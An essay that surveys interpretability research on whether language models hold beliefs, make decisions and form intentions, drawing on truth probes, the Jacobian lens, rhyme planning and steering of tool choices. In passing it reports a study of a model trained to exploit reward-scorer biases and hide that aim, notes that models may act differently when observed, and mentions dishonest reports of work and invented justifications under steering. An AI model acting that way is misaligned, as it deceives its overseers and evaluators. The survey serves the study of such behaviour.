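The taking condition threatens to start a regress, which Lewis Carroll described in 1895. Suppose the nurse's taking is a further belief, that a reading of 39°C supports the conclusion that the child has a fever. She now has two premises, the reading and this belief. To infer anything from them, she must take the two together to support the conclusion, which adds a third premise, and so on without end, so she would never conclude that the child has a fever.

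Boghossian acknowledges this problem and ends up treating the ability to follow a rule of inference as one that can't be explained in simpler terms. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum avoid the problem by dropping the condition, since their "bare inferential transitions" involve no taking. One compromise is to treat taking as a disposition, such as the nurse's disposition to stop relying on the display if she learns that the thermometer is broken, even though it still shows 39°C. This disposition isn't a premise, so it doesn't start a regress. Researchers can also test for it by giving a model evidence that a source is unreliable. The model should keep its record of what the source reported but become less confident in the conclusion. Boghossian would probably find this account too weak, because a mechanism could have the disposition without appreciating any reason.

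The most demanding condition comes from Kant's account of apperception, which requires a thinker to be able to ascribe the judgment to herself. The nurse can think "I believe he has a fever" and notice that this conflicts with something else she believes. A dog that runs to the door when it hears a key, and behaves differently if a stranger comes in, may well take its owner to be home. But it presumably can't think of this as its own opinion.

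### The search for a mark of truth

If a model takes some sentences to be true and others to be false, the difference might show in its activations. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected true and false sentences about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They ran the sentences through a language model and trained a small neural network to sort the activations into true and false. To check that this classifier hadn't just learned facts about particular topics, they tested it on a topic left out of its training. Its accuracy averaged 71% for one language model and 83% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's title claims more than this, because the model wasn't lying when it read false sentences that the researchers had supplied.

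Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested the method on negated sentences in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth value, so a classifier that detected truth should have reversed its output. But classifiers trained on affirmative sentences failed to generalise to negated ones, as Friedman and Duede (2026) recount in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. The classifiers must have relied at least partly on something else that true affirmative sentences share.

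Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used a simpler method on Llama 2 models in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They averaged the activations for true sentences, did the same for false ones, and subtracted:

θ = average(true) − average(false)

The product θ·h then measures how far an activation h lies toward the "true" end. Probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish–English translations almost perfectly, although the two kinds of sentence have little in common apart from being true or false. Marks and Tegmark also considered whether such a direction merely tracks how likely a sentence is to appear in text. Negated sentences are evidence against this, because the false ones are often more likely. After "Paris is not in", for example, "France" is more probable than "Japan", though it makes the sentence false.

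Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation of the failures on negation in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). They found that two directions matter, and that an activation is roughly

h ≈ m + τg + τps

Here m is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction g has the same effect in affirmative and negated sentences, but the effect of s reverses when the sentence is negated.

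Suppose that g and s are at right angles, with g 1 unit long and s 2 units long. In affirmative sentences, true and false differ along g + s, so a classifier that sees only affirmative sentences will learn that combined direction. With the topic average m removed, it gives these scores:

| Sentence | True? | Score along g + s | Score along g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 5 | 1 |
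| Paris is in Japan | No | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | 3 | −1 |

The combined direction misclassifies both negated sentences, while g alone classifies all four sentences correctly. Bürger and colleagues reached 94% accuracy on simple statements with a classifier based on their analysis.

Friedman and Duede think it would be very unlike human mental life for a model to have a truth direction that it used in only a few cases. But the formula suggests a less strange role for s. Its contribution is positive for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so it tracks whether Paris is in the named country, regardless of the "not". Anyone assessing a denial has to work out whether the denied claim is true, and s could represent that step.

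Later studies found more mixed results. Yuntai Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that not every model has a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models have stronger ones, especially where negation is involved. Stefan Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-Value Judgment in Language Models*, came closer to testing whether models respond to evidence. They placed supporting or contradicting sentences before a claim and checked whether probes then rated the claim differently. The ratings generally depended on the context, but sentences that should have made no difference often affected them too. So something in these models responds to evidence, but not reliably enough to show that it responds because the sentences are evidence.

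### Four standards applied to one direction

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for saying that an internal state represents a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Judging and believing both involve taking something to be true, so a state that fails these standards is probably neither a judgment nor a belief. Marks and Tegmark's θ, fitted to sentences about cities and the negations of those sentences, is a good test case.

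To meet the standard of accuracy, θ should classify sentences as true where the model could be expected to have true beliefs. It does this well for simple facts such as the location of Oslo. However, researchers fit θ using their own labels, so a high score might reflect what is true rather than what the model believes. Cases where the model is wrong can help distinguish the two. If a model consistently answers that people use only 10% of their brains, θ should classify that sentence as true; otherwise, it is tracking something other than the model's beliefs.

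Coherence requires the ratings to be consistent with each other. If a probe based on θ gives "Oslo is in Norway" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Oslo is not in Norway" about 0.1. It should also give "Oslo is in Norway and Lima is in Peru" no more than 0.9, since a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. Including negated sentences when fitting θ helps meet the first requirement but doesn't guarantee the second.

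The uniformity standard requires the same representation across subjects. θ's success with numbers and translations is encouraging, but both are simple factual matters. It would be stronger evidence of uniformity if θ also worked for claims about people's motives or the events of a long story.

To test whether a model uses θ, Marks and Tegmark gave it a list of statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and had it fill in the last label. When they pushed the activations for a false statement along θ, the model tended to label it TRUE, and when they pushed a true statement the other way, the model tended to label it FALSE. The model therefore uses θ to label statements. A person who judges that Oslo is in Norway also relies on that judgment when nobody has asked where Oslo is, for instance when she changes money before a trip. For the model's use to be comparable, pushing "Oslo is in Norway" toward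 false would have to change the currency it recommends for a trip there. Friedman and Duede report that Simon Goldstein and Levinstein still find the evidence on use unclear.

On this evidence, θ represents simple statements as true in a functional sense. Whether the model judges them true or false depends mostly on how it uses θ, and there is the least evidence about that.

### Belief and acceptance

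Friedman and Duede argue that current probes can't distinguish believing something from merely accepting it, a distinction they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as a sufficient basis for action, whether or not you believe it. An engineer designing a lift may accept that every trip will carry the maximum load, although she knows most won't. Like a belief, what she accepts guides her work, has to fit with her other assumptions, and could concern any subject. What she accepts is false, but people also accept many truths, so accuracy doesn't reliably distinguish acceptance from belief.

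Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, whereas acceptance also depends on what is at stake. At dinner, where less is at stake, the engineer would say that the lift usually runs half empty. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to find out what a model believes by changing the evidence and the practical stakes separately and observing how the model responds.

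Friedman and Duede propose doing this by studying the model's behaviour in many kinds of conversation. Researchers could vary the model's training or standing instructions, the prompts, its tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it can draw on. The idea comes from neuroscientists who argue that nobody can understand a brain mechanism without knowing what behaviour it serves. Weakly electric fish, for instance, find prey by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Scientists had mapped how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They tried more localised signals only after observing how the fish catch prey, and this led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

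The objection seems right about the probes researchers have used so far. If a probe is trained only on a list of facts about cities, the stakes never vary in its training data. But Friedman and Duede present this as a problem of dataset design, and researchers can vary the stakes when they read activations just as they can when they read answers.

In some cases, the activations would be more informative. Suppose a model reads in a field guide that a certain mushroom is edible. One user wants to label a photograph of the mushroom, and another wants to eat it. The model tells the second user not to risk it. The model may be less confident that the mushroom is edible when someone plans to eat it, as acceptance would suggest, or it may be equally confident with both users but more cautious with the second because a mistake would be worse. Since both explanations fit the advice, a thoroughly tested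 truth direction could help to distinguish them. The rating of "this mushroom is edible" would be lower for the second user if the model were less confident, and the same for both users if it were only more cautious.

Behaviour can also mislead when a model has learned to conceal something, and Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may behave differently when they detect observation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit the biases of the programs that score its answers, and to hide this aim. Gurnee and colleagues used a new method that translates activations into a ranked list of words. They found "reward" and "bias" near the top of the list even when someone asked the model for 17 × 23. Neither word appeared for a comparison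 model without the hidden aim. The two words don't amount to a belief, but they reveal more about the hidden aim than the answer to the multiplication would.

Researchers with internal evidence still need the variation that Friedman and Duede ask for, because a probe can't distinguish belief from acceptance without it. Friedman and Duede also mention the view that beliefs may be fragmented, with different ones guiding a person in different contexts. If that view is right, a change of context alone wouldn't show acceptance in their test, and researchers would have to change only the stakes.

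### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues investigated which of a model's internal states the model can report and reason with. This is relevant to whether a model could ascribe a judgment to itself, since it would at least have to be able to report the judgment's content.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives each activation a list of words that it makes the model more likely to say, either now or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activation h affects the final activations at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J that stands in for all the remaining layers:

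word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the result, W turns it into a score for each word or word fragment, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many texts shows what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, which may differ from the next word in a particular text. The researchers define an activation's J-space component as the part that a small number of these words, usually 25 at most, can describe. This component accounted for no more than a tenth of the variation in activations.

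The researchers then changed these components. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the answer. They swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", and the model said "Rugby". To test whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the activation, they split the representations of many concepts into parts inside and outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for swapping the much larger outside part at the same strength.

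The J-space also carries intermediate steps in reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model outputs 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although it is not in the text. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to 6. In 50 problems of this kind, swaps produced the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time. This is good evidence of a bare inferential transition, but it doesn't test the taking condition. To test that, researchers would have to leave "spider" in place and introduce a reason to doubt that it supports the answer.

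A model can also use information that it isn't ready to report. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties changed that answer to "65", but the same swap didn't affect where the model broke its lines. These results don't settle whether the model could report the count all along, which would be close to Kant's requirement that the "I think" could accompany a representation. The reported count may be a different internal state from the one that controls the line breaks. If so, the report doesn't show that the model could ever access the controlling state.

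### From reporting a content to ascribing a judgment

Judging takes much more than having a word ready to say. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared in the lens, but nobody would say that the model had judged anything about oranges. Gurnee and colleagues also note that the lens shows a loose collection of words but not how they fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from the thought that spiders have eight legs, a question about whether they do, or a denial that they do. So the lens alone can't show that a state has content that could be true or false, let alone that the model takes that content to be true.

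To ascribe a judgment to itself, a model would also need to represent the judgment as its own. In one experiment that seems to test this, researchers told the model that they might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what the thought was. When they injected the direction for "lightning", the model reported lightning, and similar injections succeeded in most trials. But in the example they describe, they had written the start of the model's answer, including the claim that it had detected a thought. With the same opening but no injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". That word was prominent in the lens, so this answer may also have reflected something inside the model. The experiment is good evidence that the model can name what is in its J-space, but weaker evidence that it can tell whether it has a thought to report.

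Other results concern what the researchers call self-monitoring. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then made its answer begin with the option it had rejected. "BUT" became prominent in the lens immediately afterwards, much more than when they made the model begin with a factual error. Yet the model argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases, while it almost never defended the factual errors. This is some evidence of a stand that the model's text doesn't express. It also counts against relying on behaviour alone, since a reader would conclude that the model favoured the option it was defending.

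In another test, the model had to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept. The concept turned up in the lens anyway, and so did "damn", in 82% of trials. The figure was 30% in the same model before it was trained as an assistant. The researchers tentatively call this a trace of metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). They admit that the word might be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. The two are hard to separate with these prompts because there were hardly any successes to compare with the failures.

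Kant's condition is about what a thinker could do, and one experiment suggests that what a model would say if asked affects what it does when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain relevant ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. When they tested it without interruptions, its dishonesty in reporting on its work fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppressing 176 words related to ethics and reflection in the J-space raised the score to 0.22. So being ready to state a principle and acting on it seem to rely on some of the same internal processes, though the model could still state a principle without regarding it as its own.

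### What the researchers claim and what critics dispute

The researchers claim that models have a small set of representations available for report, deliberate control and flexible reasoning. They compare this set to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory. According to that theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences, and don't claim that the network has the full structure the theory describes. They also found the J-space in a model without assistant training, where it favoured no particular point of view. They conclude that a workspace can exist without anything that plays the role of a self. If so, finding a workspace in a model doesn't show whether the model meets the self-ascription condition.

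Anthropic's public summary is less careful. Anthropic reports that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" when researchers blocked its J-space, but could still recall simple facts. In the study, heavy suppression reduced performance on two-step reasoning problems to almost zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgments. However, performance on trivia questions, which mostly test factual recall, fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

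The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks the main result was close to guaranteed. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, he argues that the lens selects states for their tendency to lead to reports, so it is unsurprising that they are reportable. He adds that reports can't test a theory that equates consciousness with reportability. He also cites someone else's early analysis of open models, which didn't find the sharp division into early, middle and late layers that Gurnee and colleagues show for Sonnet 4.5.

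Hoel's objection is strong against any argument from these results to consciousness, but less damaging to the claims about reasoning. The definition of the lens doesn't imply that swapping "spider" for "ant" will turn 8 into 6, or that a swap will change a reported line length but not the line breaks. The open-model analysis matters if it holds up, though it concerns the layers and not these interventions. *J-Space* (2026), a community article from outside Anthropic, applied the lens to an open Gemma model with 34 layers and found "spiders" at layer 21 for a similar prompt, before an older method showed the word. This was a single example with no intervention, so it gives some support to the readout but not to its causal role. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the lens finds something significant, but calls it an imperfect approximation of any underlying space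 and says the model doesn't always use such a space.

Anthropic also invited outside comments. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, say the study meets their criterion of global availability. They see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring, and suggest testing whether the J-space represents the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge. This would be a better test for judging than "damn", because someone who can attribute a judgment to herself can usually also say how sure she is. They add that Claude probably lacks any sense of a continuous self, since it has no body and conversations don't change its long-term connections.

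In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors distinguish a set of accessible representations from a unified stream of them. They think the study gives strong evidence for a set, but they aren't yet convinced that there is a stream. Perhaps some representations are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with stories, and the two groups have little influence on each other. Kant's condition requires something closer to a stream, since a single thinker must be able to bring her representations together and count them all as hers. The most relevant evidence so far is that some attention heads, the units that move information between positions, copy J-space contents better than other contents. But this is true only on average, so each head might copy only part of the J-space.

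## Testing the words decide and intend

The choice of a token is the obvious place to look for a decision in a language model, but the sampler makes that choice, not the network. The network's last step gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting controlled by whoever runs the model. Suppose the only candidates are "tea", with a logit of 2, and "coffee", with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. At 0.5, they are 0.88 and 0.12. The sampler then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs "tea" if the number is below its probability.

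### What the network leaves to the sampler

If the random number is 0.8, the output is "coffee" at a temperature of 1 and "tea" at 0.5. The network computed the same two logits in both cases, so they can't have determined on their own which drink the text would name. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) likewise defines the step from logits to token as a separate function.

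The logits alone don't show that the network decided on the probabilities instead. People can decide to leave a matter to chance, as when a couple toss a coin over where to eat, but the couple could have picked a restaurant themselves. To say the same of the network, someone would have to show that it could have favoured one drink more strongly and that something in it settled against doing so.

"Decide" may better describe the whole model, including the sampler, since it does end up with one token. But the sampler's random draw can then settle matters that seem to call for a decision. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) tested Google's PaLM-2 model on questions about whether a certain year was even or odd. When the answer began with the most likely token, the model went straight to "even" or "odd" and was often wrong. When it had to begin with certain less likely tokens,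 such as the one ranked fourth, it worked out the year first. With an ordinary sampler, a random number could determine whether the model guesses or works out the answer.

When the network puts nearly all the probability on one token, the sampler almost always picks that token. States inside the network that fix an outcome before sampling are therefore better candidates for decisions than the sampling step.

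### Rhymes chosen a line ahead

The "rabbit" couplet is the best-known candidate. Lindsey and colleagues found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break. Changing these features affected the last word only when the change was made at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" in "like a starving rabbit", so they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

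To test how general this was, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

One of the successful injections shows how this differs from a poet's plan. After the line "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall," Haiku with "green" injected wrote "And all the world is wet and green." The injected word shaped the whole line, but it doesn't rhyme with "fall", and a poet who meant to write a rhyming couplet would have dropped it. Features that Haiku activates without injection may fit the rhyme better, since rhyming features help to activate them.

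It is also unclear whether Haiku had settled on "rabbit" at the line break, since the "habit" features were active too. Both words seem to have still been candidates, with "rabbit" favoured.

Other models plan less. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a strict test: a representation counts as a plan only if it helps cause both the planned word and earlier words that prepare for it. Some models pass in simple cases. A feature for "accountant", for example, makes a model write "an" instead of "a", and the output changes when researchers remove the feature. When writing couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

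In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui looked for signs of rhyme planning in three families of open models at more than ten sizes. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line boundary in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. In the other models, a researcher could have reported, from the probe alone, a plan that the model wasn't following.

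### Answering when the name is familiar

The choice between answering and declining is a more promising case, because training gives the assistant both options. Haiku declines unless a familiar name suppresses its "can't answer" features. The familiar name also suppresses features for unknown names, which seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

The same mechanism helps to explain why Haiku wrongly attributed a paper to Andrej Karpathy. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, even though Haiku had no information about his papers. When they strongly inhibited the features for known names and answers, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and Haiku eventually declined to answer. This is good evidence about the cause of the mistake, but it comes from a single prompt, and they give no success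 rate.

Functionally, then, something in Haiku settles whether it answers. A card-operated lock also has a mechanism that settles which of two states it is in, but the lock doesn't decide anything. People also make quick decisions from a single cue, so relying on one doesn't by itself show that Haiku isn't deciding. A shopper may buy the only brand of coffee she recognises, but she would choose differently if she read that the brand had been recalled, or if a friend had asked for another one.

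Researchers could test Haiku for this flexibility by telling it that a guess is welcome, or that a wrong answer would have serious consequences, and checking whether the same features respond. If the balance between those features shifted sensibly with the stakes, "decide" would describe Haiku better than it describes the door. The experiment would support only the claim that the name was familiar enough to suppress the default if nothing but the name's familiarity mattered.

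Lindsey and colleagues' results also suggest that Haiku encodes recognizing a request as harmful separately from refusing it, a sign that judging and deciding can be separate processes. In a less serious case, *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) reports that models represent a person's purpose in sending a message more reliably than they act on it. When someone shares a finished project, a model may critique the code even though its activations carry information about why she shared it.

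### Plans in a puzzle game

Networks that play games offer clearer cases of planning. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a warehouse until each one is on a marked square. Since players can't pull boxes, a single bad push may make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to plan the route in advance.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that carries its internal state from one move to the next. They found a representation of its plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead and had a causal effect on them. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps of a level. At the start, the network sometimes "paced" in cycles, which gave it extra computation before it had to commit to moving a box. They showed that training rewards this behaviour.

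*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports a similar benefit from giving the network more time before it has to move. Showing it the first view of the puzzle ten times raised its solve rate by 4.7%. The paper also explains much of how the network builds its plan. Its method reads the plan directly from parts of the network, so it doesn't rely on a trained probe, which might have computed the route itself.

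The Sokoban agent is a better candidate for deciding than Haiku is at the line break, because it starts with several possible routes and ends up following one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which decodes the agent's plans square by square, suggests that some apparent mistakes in them occur because the agent is considering variations. If that is right, the plan is open at first and settled later. Researchers could test this by nudging the network toward an equally good route at different times. A nudge should change the route easily while the plan is forming and much less easily afterwards.

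Such a result would support saying that the network "decides on a route" in a fairly strong functional sense. The literal sense would still be harder to defend, because the network has only ever had one kind of aim and can't weigh finishing the puzzle against anything else. However, a chess player absorbed in a game still decides on moves, even though she isn't weighing chess against anything else either.

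### Choices that probes can read in advance

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can test whether the reasoning comes before the decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models that could either call a software tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. They trained linear probes on activations from just before the first word of reasoning. For each of two models on each of two sets of test questions, the probes predicted the eventual choice with a score above 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. More than 80% of these early predictions agreed with those of a probe applied at the end of the reasoning, whose predictions matched the model's actual choice almost perfectly.

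Being able to predict a choice doesn't show that anyone has made it yet. A waiter may know that a regular customer will order the fish before the customer has read the menu and decided. In this study, some questions come with a suitable tool and others don't, so a classifier that saw only the prompt might predict the choice nearly as well. Its score would provide the kind of floor that Garg recommends. Similarly, Dong, Zhou and colleagues found in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* that activations on the prompt carry information about the length of the coming response. This alone doesn't show that the model had decided how many words to write.

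Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also steered the models by pushing their activations along the difference between the average activation before "tool" responses and the average before "no tool" responses. At full strength, this changed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the questions and the direction of the push. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so the effect was specific to tool use.

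The result is less impressive than it sounds because the pushes were so large. A push of strength 1 would move the average "no tool" activation to the average "tool" activation. If the early state settled the choice, that push should change most choices. But when the model was reasoning, even a push of strength 4 changed only 3% to 16% of choices in the settings where the researchers tried it. The highest figures came from pushes of strength 12 to 30. The researchers also kept pushing while the model wrote its reasoning, so the changes don't show that the state before the reasoning was enough. The single direction they used may capture only part of what matters.

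On this evidence, "inclined" is a better word than "decided". An early inclination is like starting the running total in the drift-diffusion model closer to one bound, which makes one outcome more likely but still lets later evidence produce the other. The probes' accuracy also fell about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered later. This is easier to explain if the reasoning made the outcome uncertain again than if the outcome had been fixed from the start.

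The written reasoning doesn't reliably show which of these happened. When asked to play "Baby Shark", one model normally replied that it couldn't, because its only tool adjusted the volume. Under steering, it reasoned that setting the volume to 100 was the correct response. Two language models classified 58 cases where steering had made this model call a tool. In 53 of them, both classified the reasoning as justifying the call with invented facts or wishes.

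### An answer or just the next name

An answer probe may also detect the next word rather than a decision. Suppose a model solving a puzzle writes, "It could be Anna, but she was at the station." Just before "Anna", the activation must contain the information the network needs to write that name. A probe that finds "Anna" there has detected the next word, even though the sentence goes on to rule her out.

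In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained one probe to read the next candidate answer and another to read the final answer at the same position. They used puzzles that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, nearly always solved. Just before the text first mentioned a wrong candidate, the next-candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time, while the final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time, when guessing would give about 19%. The final-answer probe did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, but was right 85.7% of the time one token before.

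They also replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the one before another's. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the swap. They treat this experiment as exploratory. Still, it shows how a researcher could control what a model says next with hardly any effect on its final answer.

The pattern reversed with Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next option, even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it was tracking the model's eventual answer rather than the correct one. Han and colleagues can't say what caused the reversal, because the task, model, positions and type of probe all differed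 between the two settings. They conclude that even a probe that reads the final answer well doesn't show when a model commits to it.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026), by Siddharth Boppana and colleagues, interrupts a model's reasoning partway through and makes it answer with a single token. This shows what the model would answer at that point, but not necessarily that it has decided. A juror can also name a verdict halfway through the evidence, and most jurors who did so would still be open to hearing the rest.

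Han and colleagues describe a more relevant study, in which Scalena and colleagues measured how much each reasoning step still affects the answer. The study found a sharp boundary that probes could detect from the activations. If steps before the boundary can change the answer and steps after it can't, the answer is settled at the boundary. That is much of what "decide" means, and it is a better test than the earliest point at which a probe succeeds. The test would still not show whether the model settled on its answer because of the reasons it had written down.

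### Williams's five marks of intention

A decision often produces an intention, which must keep guiding what happens next. Some researchers use "intention" much more loosely. *Intention Collapse* (2026), for example, applies the term to a model's whole internal state before it produces output, without claiming that the model literally thinks as people do. By that definition, every model has an intention before every word, so finding one would not be a discovery.

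The philosopher Iwan Williams, a co-author of *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, uses a stricter standard. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *#26 Iwan Williams*, he explains five marks of intention, drawing heavily on Michael Bratman for the last two.

| Mark | What it means | Williams's example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state's job is to change the world, not to describe it | Intending to put beer in the fridge, as opposed to believing it is there |
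| Distant outcomes | It can concern the far future as well as the next moment | Intending to retire in one's sixties |
| Abstraction | It can leave the details open | Intending to get a well-paid job of some kind |
| Commitment | It settles between options and resists reconsideration | Intending to eat the cake, as opposed to being tempted by it |
| Planning | It leads to further intentions and rules out conflicting ones | Buying tickets because one intends to go on holiday |

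Williams thinks a state can have these marks to different degrees, so the question of whether a model has intentions may not have a clear answer. His method resembles what Friedman and Duede call the representationalist approach, which checks how far a candidate state performs the functions characteristic of an attitude.

He applies the marks to two kinds of state in language models, function vectors and output features. Function vectors are directions that represent a task. For example, a model given the prompt "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up" will continue with "down". Researchers can extract a vector for "give the opposite" and use it to make the model give opposites in other contexts. Output features make a model more likely to say a particular thing, such as "Austin". According to the abstract of his paper on PhilPeople, models have representations that are like intentions in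 many respects, some perhaps surprising, but that differ from human intentions in important ways.

Function vectors do well on directive function, since adding one changes what the model does. In tests on 12 tasks and six models, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found that function vectors can steer a model even when the logit lens, which translates activations into likely next words, can't recover the answer from the model's activations. This fits the idea that a function vector works as an instruction rather than a prediction of a particular word, such as "down", although the activations might contain the answer in a form the lens can't decode.

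Their abstraction is more limited. Lindsey and colleagues found features for opposites in Haiku that worked in English, French and Chinese. Replacing these with synonym features from an English prompt made Haiku give a synonym in whichever language it was using. But *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that function vectors for the same concept were almost unrelated when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. A person who intends to name opposites doesn't need a separate intention for each question format. The paper also identified "concept vectors" that were more stable across formats.

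Output features range from the specific "say Austin" to the more abstract "say a capital". They mostly concern the next word or so, though the "rabbit" features concern the word at the end of a line. These features also show a little of what Williams means by planning, because they promote "like" as a means to the rhyme. This plan is very short compared with saving for retirement, but "distant" is a matter of degree, and a child's intentions may extend only a few hours ahead.

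In *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, Williams and several co-authors reach a more favourable conclusion about art. They distinguish three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought an artist needs, and argue that all three may arise in at least some generative models. This is compatible with his mixed result, since the intentions needed to make a picture may be less demanding than the full set of five marks.

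### Does anything resist reconsideration?

Commitment is the hardest mark to find. In its simpler sense, it means settling on one of several conflicting options. Someone can want both to eat a cake and to lose weight, but she can't sensibly intend both. By this standard, Haiku's "rabbit" and "habit" features are more like desires than intentions, because both were active at once and only one word could end the line.

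Commitment also means resisting reconsideration. A man who has decided to take the 6.40 train doesn't reopen the question every time he sees a bus, though he will if the line closes. The test for a language model is whether later positions keep using the planned word when there is some reason to drop it. Unchanged "rabbit" features at the line break don't show this. Once the network has computed its activations there, nothing it writes afterwards can alter them, because each position draws only on earlier ones. The features would stay the same for the rest of the line even if later positions stopped using them.

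The steering experiments come closest to testing this. On one set of questions, full-strength steering away from tool use failed to change the choice of GLM-Z1-9B, one of the two models, in 89 of 100 cases. When the same steering failed to change the other model's choice, that model's reasoning was on average 2.3 times as long as usual. The steering may have failed simply because it missed whatever controls the choice. It also changes activations without giving the model a reason to change course, so these results don't establish that either model stuck to a decision after an inner struggle.

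When the models did give way under steering, their reasons were sometimes too weak to justify it. One user asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton. Before the reasoning began, the probe put the probability that the model would call a search tool at 0.9992. Under steering, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that the tool might also need the name of the state, and the model asked the user for more details. An intention in Williams's sense should survive a doubt this small. Han and colleagues also mention work by Li and colleagues in which models showed roughly the opposite of commitment, changing their answers under pressure although their reasoning stayed the same.

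A fairer test would compare how a model responds to good and bad reasons for changing a plan. Once the model has planned a rhyme or begun a long task, researchers could add an irrelevant remark in one run and a remark that makes the plan a bad one in another. They would then examine both the model's behaviour and its internal state. A committed system should carry on after the irrelevant remark and reconsider after the relevant one. A system that always carries on is rigid, and one that changes after either remark is barely committed. The Sokoban networks would be good subjects, because researchers can read their plans directly and could close off a route halfway through a level.

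### Asking a model what it meant to say

People can usually tell whether they meant to say something. If a woman reads "bread" in an email she supposedly wrote about her tax return, she will probably assume it is a mistake. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Jack Lindsey's experiments, which Anthropic published in 2025, on whether Claude models can do something similar.

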